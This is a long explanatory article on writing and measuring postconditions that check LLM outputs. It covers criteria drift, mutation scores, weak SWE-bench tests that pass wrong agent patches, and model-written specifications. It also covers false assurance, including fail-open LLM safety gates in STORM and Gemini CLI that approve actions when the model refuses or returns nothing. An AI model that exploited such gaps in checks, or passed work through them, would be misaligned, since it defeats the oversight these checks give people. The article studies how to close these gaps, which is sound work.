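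Shankar and colleagues say that one check *subsumes* another if it catches every failure the other would catch. A check that the reply is a list of at least two items subsumes a check that the reply is a list, so the program needs only the stricter one. This is the last rule in step 5, and it also protects checks that look useless on a small sample. For a program that wrote emails to new customers, a single check separated all 43 good emails from all 55 bad ones. Selecting checks only by their results on the sample kept just that one. SPADE's other method kept ten more because that check did not subsume them, and they might catch failures that the sample did not contain.

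*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to a larger collection, with 2,087 prompts that developers had shared publicly and 12,623 criteria for their outputs. GPT-4o wrote a list of criteria for each prompt, added what it had missed, and then removed criteria that were wrong, redundant, irrelevant or hard to test. The later passes improved the lists. When people reviewed 20 of the first lists, they added an average of 1.35 criteria to each and removed 1.1, but in 200 final lists they added an average of fewer than 0.02 and removed fewer than 0.2.

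One prompt in the collection asks for at most five highlights from a financial table. Vir and colleagues consider "no more than five highlights" a good criterion. They reject "the highlights should be specific" as too vague to measure, and "no spelling mistakes" because it isn't particular to the task. They judge criteria by what the prompt asks for, but acknowledge that a model wrote the criteria and may have missed what the developers intended. Prompts also leave out checks that their authors didn't think to mention. For example, a prompt might ask for the supplier, dates, lines, tax and total of an invoice without mentioning that someone should compare the supplier with a purchase order.

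### Revising criteria after seeing outputs

A developer who follows the six steps will still get the list wrong at first. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine experienced practitioners write checks with EvalGen, which suggests criteria and writes several versions of each check. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the version that best matches those marks. The sample task was to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags.

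Participants needed criteria to mark the outputs, but they revised those criteria as they marked, an effect that Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Some added a criterion when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others changed what an existing one meant. Two participants first required every extracted name to be a proper noun, but later wanted to require only that most were. One participant took the ban on hashtags to mean that nothing should be extracted from "#Nike", while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which looked for the "#" character and was right only for the second participant.

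Adding a criterion after seeing a new failure is part of step 3. Relaxing one because the model keeps breaking it is riskier, because the person or program that uses the output may still need it to be met. For example, if the extracted names are used to search an encyclopedia, an ordinary word among them causes the same trouble however often the model includes one. The original criterion may also have been too strict, which can be checked by returning to step 1 and asking what the output is for. When a criterion changes, the earlier marks should be reviewed. One participant marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous marks, and a check fitted to such marks will reproduce an outdated standard.

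Having people choose the criteria made a measurable difference in a separate comparison of EvalGen and SPADE on two programs. The first program wrote product descriptions. EvalGen's four checks, based on criteria people chose, caught 73% of the bad outputs, while SPADE's nine automatically chosen checks caught 49%. Both sets rejected 39% of the good outputs. The second program extracted information from medical conversations. Both sets caught only a third of its bad outputs, although EvalGen used three checks and SPADE used five.

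Later teams have planned for revision from the start. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) describes a teaching chatbot whose developers had experts edit a draft list of criteria, then showed them real outputs with an LLM judge's scores. This second step exposed disagreements that the written list had not. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives scoring criteria from outputs. The paper reports that collecting criteria this way was not enough for scoring, because the rules also had to account for all the inputs together, including edge cases.

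For the invoice program, a practical approach is to compare perhaps 20 real records with their pages before writing any code, and again whenever the company changes its model or prompt. A participant in the EvalGen study suggested that the tool should force everyone to look at that many examples first.

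## How to measure what a postcondition misses

The six invoice conditions catch every wrong record in the accompanying table, as expected, because those records guided the choice of conditions. To learn how many other errors get through, the company has to test the conditions on records it already knows to be right or wrong.

### Known-good and known-bad outputs

Correct records show how often the check falsely rejects, and wrong records show how often it falsely accepts. If the check rejects 6 of 200 correct records, then t, the chance that a correct output passes, is about 97%. If it passes 12 of 40 wrong records, then f, the chance that a wrong output passes, is about 30%. The company needs both rates to judge the check.

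Correct records are easy to collect because most records are correct and a clerk can confirm them against the original invoice. A random sample of them gives the rate at which the check rejects correct records, but it may not include credit notes, discounts or suppliers with two tax rates, which a check tends to reject. It helps to keep a separate list of these unusual invoices and run the check on all of them whenever someone edits a condition.

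Wrong records take more work to find. The clerk has to read records that passed as well as records that failed, because false accepts are found only among those that passed. If the generator errs on 6% of invoices, the clerk has to read almost 700 records to find 40 wrong ones. Records that someone used while writing the conditions don't count, because the conditions already fit them.

### A small mutation score

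An easier way to get wrong outputs is to damage correct ones. Mutation testing began as a way to test the tests of ordinary programs. For example, the tester changes a plus sign to a minus and sees whether any test fails. Each damaged copy is a mutant, and the *mutation score* is the share of mutants that the tests catch.

Here are ten mutants of the correct Harlow Paper record, with the result of running the six conditions on each.

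| Change to the correct record | Result |
|---|---|
| Total is 102.00, not 120.00 | caught |
| Tax is 2.00, not 20.00 | caught |
| First line is 44.00, not 40.00 | caught |
| Last line deleted | caught |
| Dates swapped | caught |
| Supplier is Harlow Print | caught |
| Due date is 12 April, not 2 April | passes |
| Invoice date is 8 March, not 3 March | passes |
| First two lines are 42.00 and 33.50, not 40.00 and 35.50 | passes |
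| First two lines in the opposite order | passes |

If nobody uses the order of the lines, the last record is still correct and ought to pass. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count. That leaves nine wrong records, of which the check caught six:

$$\text{mutation score} = \frac{\text{wrong mutants caught}}{\text{all wrong mutants}} = \frac{6}{9} \approx 67\%$$

The list of misses is more useful than the score. Two of the three misses involve dates, and the rule about payment terms from the previous section would catch both, which would raise the score to 8/9.

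The score gives every mutant equal weight, but the generator makes some errors far more often than others, so a score of 67% does not mean that f is 33%. If 70 of the generator's next 100 wrong records have a misread due date and the other 30 have a wrong total, the check will catch only the wrong totals, which are 30% of the wrong records.

### Why mutants may not resemble real errors

If a developer removes the two conditions that compare the tax and the total with the page, the score on the nine mutants is still 6/9, because the rule that the lines and tax add up to the total catches the same four damaged amounts. The two conditions are not redundant, though, because without them the record with the missing line and the reduced tax and total passes the checks.

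Each damaged amount in the table is easy to catch because it contradicts the rest of its record. But a language model writes the whole record, so its errors can be consistent with one another. A better set of mutants would include coordinated damage, such as deleting a line and recomputing everything below it, though someone has to think of each kind of damage before it can be tested.

Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, raised the same objection to mutants of programs. A mutant that differs from the correct program in one or two operators may look nothing like the mistakes people make, such as choosing the wrong kind of loop. They had GPT-3.5 attempt each programming problem 200 times and kept the distinct attempts that failed the tests. When this gave too few, they added programs that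 the model had written with a deliberate error. The deliberate errors were easier to catch; in one setting, GPT-4's postconditions caught an average of 52% of all the wrong programs but only 40% of those with natural errors.

For the invoice program, the best wrong records for measuring f are therefore the ones its own generator produced. If the company changes generators, it has to collect new wrong records and measure f again, because the new model makes different errors. As the HumanEval measurements showed, the same check often misses a larger share of a more capable model's errors.

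### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the check catches all 30 of the wrong records in a sample. If it really missed 10% of wrong records, the chance of seeing no miss in 30 would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a true rate of 10% is unlikely but not absurd. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would give so clean a result less than 5% of the time. For n wrong outputs and no misses, the highest rate left is

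$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Wrong outputs tested, none missed | Highest f left at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

The remaining doubt about f matters most for weak generators. If a generator is right 30% of the time and t is 0.95, all passing outputs are correct when f is 0, but only 81% are correct when f is 9.5%. A test in which the postcondition rejects all 30 wrong records is consistent with both values of f.

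Showing that f is below 1% takes about 300 wrong records, and at an error rate of 6% a clerk would have to read 5,000 invoices to find them. A script can produce 300 mutants in a second, but the bound then applies to the errors the script introduces rather than the generator's. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, so thirty misreadings of the same smudged letterhead provide little more evidence than one.

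### Postconditions written by models

Since writing conditions is slow, developers increasingly ask a model to do it, and researchers have had to work out how to grade the result. Endres and colleagues used two measures. Each of their 164 Python problems came with a description, a reference program r known to be right, and a set T of test inputs. A postcondition is *correct* if it accepts the reference program's output on every input in T. Its *completeness* is the share of the wrong programs in a set M that it catches on at least one input:

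$$\text{completeness} = \frac{|\{c \in M : \text{the condition is false for } c(i) \text{ for some } i \in T\}|}{|M|}$$

The first measure looks for false rejects and the second for false accepts.

The prompt that did better on one measure did worse on the other. When GPT-4 was prompted for a condition covering the whole task, 63% of its conditions were correct, and the correct ones caught 85% of the wrong programs on average. When it was prompted for a simple condition on one aspect of the task, 77% were correct, and those caught 52%. Endres and colleagues labelled 900 of the simpler conditions by hand and found that the most common component was a test of the output's type, which appeared in 47% of them. Conditions with a type test caught 27% of the wrong programs, whereas those that set part of the output equal to a computed value caught 89%. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later work uses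 the same two measures.

Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, found a fault that T had hidden. One problem asks for the largest prime factor of n, where n is greater than 1 and not prime. GPT-4's postcondition required the result to be a prime that divides n, but not the largest one, so it could produce a false accept by passing a smaller prime factor. It also didn't specify which values of n it covered. CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that make an assertion fail, therefore reported a bug in the reference program at n = 1, which the task had excluded. The program was correct, so this was a false alarm.

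Such alarms were typical. With the 2023 prompt, 86.6% of GPT-5's postconditions were correct on the test inputs, but only 13.0% survived when CrossHair searched for violations for up to a minute. When Richter and Wehrheim also asked for preconditions, 81.1% survived. The 13.0% figure is unfairly low because the 2023 prompt did not include a request for preconditions. When they supplied the right preconditions to both sets of postconditions, the gap between the two prompts shrank to about ten percentage points.

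Omitting preconditions still matters in practice. Richter and Wehrheim tested full contracts and postconditions alone on 31 real bugs in student-level programs. CrossHair found 14 of the bugs with GPT-5's full contracts but only 3 with the postconditions alone, because without preconditions it mostly reported violations on inputs that no caller should send. Similarly, an invoice program that doesn't check its input would report a generator error when the actual fault was a bad record of a delivery note.

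The 2026 benchmark *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi) tests whether models can write *full* postconditions, which accept every right output and reject every wrong one. The researchers rewrote 40 HumanEval problems so that models could not simply recall the originals, and asked 24 models for each postcondition ten times. They then ran each answer on pairs of an input and a possible output, some right and some wrong, and accepted it only if it classified every pair correctly. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, a postcondition that also requires the result to be at least 0 rejects −2 for the list −5, −2, −10, which is a false reject. One that doesn't require the result to be in the list accepts 20 for the list 5, 2, 10, which is a false accept.

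No model solved all 40 tasks. One task asked for the string with the longest "stutter", meaning a run of the same letter, and no model wrote a correct postcondition for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Their postconditions gave the right verdict on 93% of the pairs but also counted repeated digits, such as "11", as stutters. These are old models, and newer ones presumably do better.

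The more durable finding is that handwritten pairs can miss wrong postconditions even when they exercise every branch of every program. Prasetya and colleagues wrote 603 such pairs, then generated another 1,662 automatically, using mutants of the programs to produce wrong outputs. The new pairs showed that 32 of Claude 3.7's postconditions were wrong, or 9.6% of those that had passed the handwritten pairs.

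### Test suites as postconditions for code

The largest body of evidence on weak postconditions comes from software, where the postcondition is a suite of tests. The software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues and counts each as resolved if the agent's code change, or patch, passes tests the agent never saw. The developers who fixed the issue wrote most of these tests, and they meant them to check their own fix, not to tell every right patch from every wrong one.

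Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used mutants to find the gaps:

1. GPT-5 writes tests for the issue, including tests that run any changed code the originals skipped.
2. It then writes mutants of the developers' patch that are subtly wrong but still pass the original tests.
3. Three model votes decide whether each mutant is relevant and really wrong.
4. For each wrong mutant that survives the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to reject it.

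The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 leading agents. The top agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One issue was a request to change how Django, a web framework, passes a database password to another program. The password has to be text, so the developers' patch converts it. The original test used only a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches and concluded that 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

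Running more of the code exposed few more of these errors. A test can run a faulty line without checking the part of the result that the line gets wrong. The first batch of new tests rejected at least one passing patch on 190 of the 500 issues. Adding tests for skipped code raised this to 198, and the tests aimed at surviving mutants raised it to 251.

Mutants can reveal gaps in a test suite that don't matter for the errors agents actually make. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found at least one behaviour-changing mutant that passed the original tests on 77% of the issues, yet their new tests lowered the resolved rates of the top ten agents by only 4.2% to 9.0%. The drop was this small partly because they produced new tests for only 211 issues, and probably also because agents don't make most of the errors a mutation tool can make.

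### SWE-Proof and formal specifications

A test suite always leaves some inputs untested. A formal specification states what must hold for every input, so that a verifier can prove it. In *SWE-PROOF*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) wrote such specifications for all 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They began by measuring what the tests missed.

Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 425 of the 500 issues (85.0%) according to the hidden tests. For each passing patch, a language model acting as auditor tried to write a new test that the patch would fail. The test counted only if the developers' own patch passed it. The auditor overturned 134 of the 425 passing patches (31.5%), leaving 291 (58.2% of all issues). The paper says that the audit overturned 26.8% of the passing patches, but that figure is the drop in percentage points across all 500 issues.

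This is better evidence than a judge's opinion, because anyone can run the test and see the two patches behave differently. But it doesn't prove that the agent's patch is wrong. If the issue doesn't specify some behaviour, two correct patches can differ there, and the auditor would wrongly count the agent's patch as a failure. An unsuccessful search doesn't prove a patch right either, so the true share could be higher or lower than 31.5%.

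A specification is also a postcondition, and it can be too weak. In one issue, a plotting library cut off the top of a histogram because it computed the plot's bounds from a simplified set of points. The specification requires the bounding box to contain every point and each of its sides to touch one. Without the second requirement, a box a thousand times too large would satisfy the specification.

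Ma and colleagues therefore tested their specifications much as the company would test its invoice check. Each specification had to accept a version of the correct fix and reject the original buggy code. It also had to reject most of the mutants made by changing one operator in the fix. Model auditors then searched for a wrong program that satisfied the specification and for correct behaviour that violated it.

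When the agent received the specifications, its success rate on the hidden tests rose from 85.0% to between 94.0% and 96.2%, depending on the verification language. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, which alone raised the rate to 88.2%. When success also required a proof and a patch that matched the proved program, the average rate fell by only 0.9 points.

A specification in structured English did not have the same effect. Agents given one passed the hidden tests in 97.8% of cases, but only 80.0% also passed the auditor's review. The comparison is imperfect because the auditor could object to any difference from the developers' patch, including in behaviour that the formal specification doesn't cover.

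Writing the specification was the hard part. When Claude had to write its own specification and prove its code against it, it resolved 83.8% to 85.6% of the issues, no better than without one. In a separate experiment, where the model's main task was to write the specification, only 56% of its attempts passed the audit. Few of the specifications were wrong about the functions they covered. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that they covered too little of what the issue required, so a developer could have a valid proof that the code met every condition even though it didn't fix the problem.

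### Patches that maintainers would not merge

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the same benchmark's tests with the judgment of project maintainers. It asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 patches by AI agents as they would any contribution, without telling them who had written each one. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge about half of the patches that pass the tests.

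That figure already allows for the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had accepted, and would have merged only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches maintainers merge 34% of the time scores 50%.

The false accept rate for behaviour is below one half, because maintainers refused some patches that worked. They gave a reason for each refusal. Some patches didn't fix the issue, some fixed it but broke other code, and others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. A clumsy patch that works is a true accept if the task is to make the program behave correctly, but a false accept if the task is to produce a patch that the project can merge, because the tests didn't check style.

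The mix of reasons changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing patches didn't solve the problem. On many issues where earlier patches had failed the tests, Claude Opus 4's patches failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. The newest of these models is more than a year old. The agents also got one attempt with no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise the patch after a review.

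METR also looked for the opposite error, where the tests reject a patch worth merging. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found this error for only one issue (3.7%). With a sample this small, the true share could be as high as 16%.

### Tests and reference answers that refuse right solutions

On a harder benchmark, false rejects are much more common. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, whose 731 public tasks need larger changes. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks, and each one was then reviewed in two ways. AI agents investigated the tasks and a researcher made the final call, which identified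 200 as broken. In a separate review, five software engineers identified 249.

Some of the broken tasks have tests that require an implementation detail the prompt never mentions, so a working solution fails. Others have prompts that omit a requirement the tests enforce, and a third group has prompts that point the model towards the wrong behaviour. A fourth group has the familiar fault of tests that accept incomplete fixes, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

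The best models pass 80.3% of the benchmark's tasks. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, those models must have passed some of the broken ones, so the score mixes false accepts with false rejects and can't be used to calculate either rate.

Strengthening a check can introduce the same fault. After Yu and colleagues generated their stricter tests, they inspected all 500 issues by hand and found that on 53 of them the new tests required something specific to the developers' patch. They corrected those tests before reporting the rejected share of 19.8%. Excluding the 53 issues instead would have lowered it to 15.2%.

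Tests written by current models can reject most wrong patches but also many correct ones. *SWEPATCHTEST* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had 12 coding agents write tests for 619 issues, then ran those tests on 27,749 patches that the official tests accept and 54,830 that they reject. The agent running GPT-5.6-sol rejected the most wrong patches, 88.6%, but accepted only 50.2% of the correct ones. Claude Opus 5 rejected 85.9% of the wrong patches and accepted 66.8% of the correct ones.

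People usually validate such a test with one known-bad output and one known-good one, by confirming that it fails on the buggy program and passes on the developers' fix. GPT-5.6-sol's tests met this standard on 59.3% of the issues, but they also classified every other patch correctly on only 9.2% of the issues. For an issue in the web server Caddy, the official tests check the order of some network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test didn't check this, and it required an error for an empty setting, which the official tests don't. The issue mentions neither requirement. So some of these "errors" are differences between two sets of tests over behavior that the task didn't specify.

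When the check compares an output with a stored answer, the stored answer may be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert review of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Of 202 text-only questions, the reviewers attributed 86 to benchmark errors, 4 to grading errors, and 8 to model errors. In a second benchmark, on condensed matter theory, experts found errors in 30 of the 50 questions and could repair 29.

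The same can happen with the company's labelled invoices. If a clerk typed 12 April where the page says 2 April, a correct record will look wrong, and a check that passes it will seem to have made a false accept. When the check and the label disagree, someone should look at the page again before deciding which is wrong.

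## How weak checks create false assurance

A company may know how often its check errs, while the clerk who handles the invoices sees only a green tick and the word "verified". The tick could mean that the reply met six conditions or only that it parsed. If the clerk trusts the record more than the tested conditions justify, the check has created *false assurance*.

### More confidence than knowledge

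Safety engineers knew about this problem long before language models. *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) uses the term *probative blindness* for an activity that gives people "subjective confidence in safety disproportionate to the knowledge it provides" about real problems. Whether a technique is blind depends on how it is used. A schema check, for example, is blind if the program reports a pass as "invoice verified" rather than "all fields present".

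A missing check is a different problem. If everyone knows that no code compares the supplier with the purchase order, nobody gains false confidence, although Harlow Print may still get the money. A check that people know to be partial isn't blind either, because a clerk who knows that the tick covers only the arithmetic will still read the supplier's name. Rae and Alexander also treat ignored warnings separately, because an activity that made people aware of a danger has served its purpose even if they then failed to act.

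In January 2013, lithium-ion batteries failed on two Boeing 787s, one parked and one in flight. The manufacturer, GS Yuasa, had inspected every battery with a CT scanner, looking for stray debris and wrinkles in the cell windings, and had rejected fewer than 1%. Investigators later found that the scanner's resolution was too low to show either kind of defect. When they took apart batteries that were already in service, they found many such defects.

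A high pass rate on a runtime check can mislead, just as a factory's low rejection rate can when inspection misses defects. A company could see a 99% pass rate with an excellent generator, or with a poor one whose errors the check can't detect.

Other reviews increased confidence but added little evidence. GS Yuasa had driven a nail through one cell in a single documented test and concluded that a short circuit would not spread to other cells. Thales, which designed the battery system, used GS Yuasa's figures in its risk analysis. Boeing used Thales's analysis, and the US aviation regulator reviewed Boeing's. The resulting safety assessment put the chance of a cell venting smoke at less than one in ten billion flight hours, but both failures happened within the first 52,000 flight hours.

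Rae and Alexander studied four accidents, chosen with hindsight, so their work doesn't show how common the problem is. One cause they hypothesize is that people who already believe a system is safe tend to run checks to demonstrate this, and to blame the check when the result is bad.

### Many checks, few complete contracts

Weng and colleagues measured how far the checks around model calls fall short of what those calls need. They studied 496 call sites, the places where a program calls a model and acts on the reply, in 40 popular open-source agent systems. These systems, which include Codex and Gemini CLI, have 13.4 million lines of code in total.

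Counting the checks in a program can't show which ones are missing, so the researchers compared the conditions the code enforced with the expected conditions, which an AI agent had derived without seeing the code.

A separate agent made the comparison and gave each of the 2,699 expected conditions a verdict. A condition was *satisfied* if the program enforced it at the right stage, firmly enough and on every path through the code. It was *partial* if the program covered only some values or paths, *misplaced* if the program enforced it too late or too weakly, and *missing* if the program had nothing corresponding to it. It was *conflicting* if the program allowed behaviour the condition forbade.

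Only 26 of the 492 call sites with expected conditions to judge (5.3%) satisfied their whole contract, and the median site satisfied a third of it. Yet the systems looked well protected by the usual measure, because 82% of the call sites had code checks both before and after the call.

The 5.3% is low partly because a site fails if it misses a single condition. The median number of conditions for one responsibility of a call was four. Overall, 37% of conditions were satisfied. If each of the four independently had that chance, all four would hold only about 2% of the time. The median of one third therefore better shows how much a typical site lacks.

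The gap was widest after the reply, where the existing checks looked strongest:

| Stage | Existing conditions tested in code | Expected conditions not satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 86% | 62% |
| In the prompt | 25% | 47% |
| After the reply | 97% | 72% |

The middle column covers only conditions that someone wrote. A program whose only postcondition is that the reply must be valid JSON would score 100% there, even though valid JSON can contain wrong values. Most of the unmet postconditions had a check that did not cover everything the call needed. Of all the expected postconditions, 8% were conflicting.

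Call sites where the LLM's reply determined what the program did next were no better. Of these, 91% had checks before and after the call, but only 5.8% satisfied their whole contract.

These figures depend on judgements about what each call needs, and other analysts might have required somewhat different conditions. Three of the paper's authors reviewed the agents' work, making 17,428 judgements, and assessed the expected conditions without access to the code. They flagged 48 of the purpose descriptions for revealing too much about the implementation, but excluding those changed the share of unmet conditions by less than one percentage point.

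### Three levels of assurance

Some of the unmet conditions existed, but at a weaker level of assurance than the call required. A condition is prompt-only if it rests on an instruction to the model, code-checked if it rests on a test in the program, and capability-bound if it rests on a limit the model cannot break.

Someone who reads "the agent pays only approved suppliers" in a list of safeguards can't tell which of the three it is, and may assume it is the strongest.

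Of the expected conditions, 29% had weaker enforcement than they needed. The shortfall was worst for conditions that required a capability limit. Only 25% of these had one, while 40% had just a code check and 8% had just an instruction in the prompt.

A label can overstate how much protection a program provides. The coding agent Codewhale has a feature that runs Python code from the model's reply, and its documentation calls this feature "sandboxed", meaning that the code runs in an isolated environment where it can do little damage. According to Weng and colleagues, there is no sandbox and nobody has to approve the code. Before running the code, the program checks only whether the reply contains any.

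### A gate that approves what it cannot read

Another common fault is a check that fails open, so that the program lets the output through when the check itself breaks.

STORM, a program that researches and writes articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate. The prompt requests "Yes." or "No." with a numbered reason. In simplified form, the code that reads the reply is:

```
if reply.startswith("No"):
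    reject(reply)
else:
    approve()
```

This works when the model follows the format. When it doesn't, the outcome depends on the first two letters:

| Model's reply | Result |
|---|---|
| No. The input violates reason 2. | rejected |
| no | approved |
| I can't help with that. | approved |
| (empty) | approved |
| Nothing is wrong with this topic. | rejected |

The refusal is the most worrying case, because a model may be most likely to refuse the topics that the gate should stop. The safer version approves only a reply of "Yes." It would falsely reject a "yes" in the wrong format, but the user can try again. The developer will probably hear about that error, whereas nobody is likely to complain about a topic that STORM wrongly approved.

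Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional policy enforcer that asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a security policy. The model must answer allow, deny or ask the user. The enforcer also returns "allow" if the reply is empty, if it doesn't parse or if the request to the model fails. The function can end in six ways, and five of them allow the action.

Two later guards would block the action if the enforcer reported an error, but they never trigger because the enforcer converts the error into an ordinary "allow". Anyone who reads only that verdict can't tell whether the model approved the action or never answered.

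Weng and colleagues found 146 cases of fail-open handling, in 30 of the 40 systems. It accounted for 57 of the 130 conflicting verdicts.

### How many of the gaps matter

An unmet condition doesn't necessarily cause harm. Weng and colleagues reviewed all 1,697 unmet conditions by hand and judged that 1,407 (83%) posed no security threat. Of those, 716 concerned the stages before the model replied. Other checks or limits stopped the bad value in 303 cases, and 137 involved values that never reached anything relevant to security. Another 84 were in unused code or needed unusual settings.

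The screen covered only security threats, so it also excluded 132 gaps whose only effect was a failed run or lower quality. A misread price on an invoice line would probably belong in this group, since it allows no unauthorised action and only makes the company's accounts wrong. Some of the other excluded gaps could also lower quality. An incomplete prompt, for example, arises before the reply but can make it worse. The 83% is therefore not the share of harmless gaps.

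A postcondition counts as unmet when the program doesn't fully enforce it. A good model may still satisfy it nearly every time, so the 72% doesn't mean that 72% of replies are wrong. But the people running these systems can't tell from passing checks how often the model satisfies it.

### When a weak check is worse than none

A weak check is usually better than none if only software uses the output, because it blocks some wrong outputs and passes the rest on as before. If a person reviews the outputs, the check may also change how carefully that person reads.

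Suppose a clerk catches a share h₀ of wrong records when there is no check. With a check in place, the check catches a share d of the wrong records, and the clerk catches a share h₁ of those that pass it. (In the earlier notation, d is 1 − f.) Without the check, a share 1 − h₀ of the errors escapes. With it, an error escapes only if it gets past both the check and the clerk, so the check makes things worse when

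$$(1-d)(1-h_1) > 1-h_0$$

The table shows what happens to 100 wrong records when h₀ = 0.7 and d = 0.3. The numbers are illustrative, not measurements.

| | Caught by the check | Caught by the clerk | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| Check, h₁ = 0.6 | 30 | 42 | 28 |
| Check, h₁ = 0.4 | 30 | 28 | 42 |
| Check, nobody reviews records that pass | 30 | 0 | 70 |

With h₁ = 0.6, the check helps slightly. With h₁ = 0.4, 12 more errors get through than with no check. When h₁ is about 0.57, the same number get through with or without the check. The last row shows what happens if the company treats the tick as a reason to stop reviewing. Stopping review lets fewer errors through only if the check catches more of them than the clerk did.

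A lower catch rate doesn't always mean that the clerk has become careless. Suppose the clerk would have caught all 30 of the errors that the check catches. Reading as carefully as ever, the clerk then finds the other 40 among the remaining 70, which is 57%. Just as many errors escape as without the check. The check does harm when the tick leads the clerk to miss errors they would otherwise have caught. It is worse than no check if these errors outnumber the ones it blocks that the clerk would have missed.

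### Whether a pass lowers scrutiny

Isolating the effect of the tick requires comparing how many of the same errors people find with and without it. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023) did this in *Lean back or lean in?* with 42 students, who searched 320 images of circuit boards for defects. Some worked alone. Others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects, and had to correct its mistakes. The researchers had scripted the marks so that the robot made no mistakes in the first three quarters of the session and then missed five defects.

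People working alone found an average of 4.2 of those five defects, while those working after the robot found 3.3. The two groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same amount of it, so the usual signs of effort would not have revealed the difference. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people kept looking at the boards but paid less attention to what they saw.

These results give h₀ = 0.85 and h₁ = 0.66. With those values, adding a check that caught less than about 55% of errors would let more errors through than having no check. The robot caught 95% of the defects over the whole session, so the person and robot together did far better than a person alone. The 55% is only a rough guide, because people would have had little trust in a robot they had seen miss half the defects.

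A later experiment did not find the same drop. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reports a study in which 57 people looked for a letter hidden in images, a task designed to resemble reading mammograms. Second inspectors saw marks from a supposed first inspector, who was reliable until the last quarter and then missed all nine targets. The second inspectors found 3.05 of those nine on average, compared with 3.21 for people working alone, a difference that could easily be chance. With 19 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

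In earlier studies that Cymek reviews, people who checked a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but those who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In a simulated chemical plant, where people did three tasks at once, second inspectors checked substantially less, but pairs still found more defects than people working alone.

The effect of reliability matters for runtime checks because a weak check can look reliable for a long time. The students could see some of the robot's misses, but a clerk who doesn't notice a false accept gets no sign that the check failed. The supplier's complaint may come weeks later and go to someone else.

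Marking suspicious passages can help people find errors. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer quiz questions using model-written answers, some with planted errors, and source documents they could open. Their scores rose from 78% without highlights to between 84% and 88% when suspect sentences were highlighted. However, the detector had flagged every sentence with a planted error, so this result provides little evidence about weak checks.

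Kamei and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they reversed the detector's labels on half of the answers. People scored 79% on those and 90% on the rest. The two halves used different questions, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

Readers may also treat text without highlights as having passed the check. When some content carries warnings, people tend to overestimate the accuracy of content that doesn't, which is called the *implied truth effect*. One participant in *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025), a study of a tool that highlights fallacies on web pages, raised this concern about text the tool had not marked.

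People sometimes catch errors that a tool has approved. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes an automatic checker for articles that make claims about data. The checker recognised only 12 of 29 misleading claims and labelled most of the others "verified". Its users identified 15 of the 29. The study had no comparison group without the tool, so it is unclear whether users would have found more on their own. One participant stopped using the checker for the rest of the session after its first wrong verdict.

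*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed 239 code reviewers, who said they were less willing to accept a change without further explanation if an AI had written it, even when the change had passed automated tests. This held for all eight types of change in the survey. The survey recorded what reviewers believe they would do and did not test whether they read passing code less closely than failing code.

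The experiments suggest that reviewers sometimes look less carefully when a check seems reliable, particularly if they are busy, but a good check usually more than makes up for the lost scrutiny. None of the experiments measured clerks reviewing model outputs that had passed a weak runtime check, where the lost scrutiny is most likely to outweigh the check's benefit.

### Reviewers that are models

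A false assurance in the prompt can do similar damage when the reviewer is an LLM judge. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, asked models to find security holes in C and C++ functions and gave them notes like those a code-analysis program might produce. In some notes they falsely described a missing safety check as present, and in others they described an existing check as missing.

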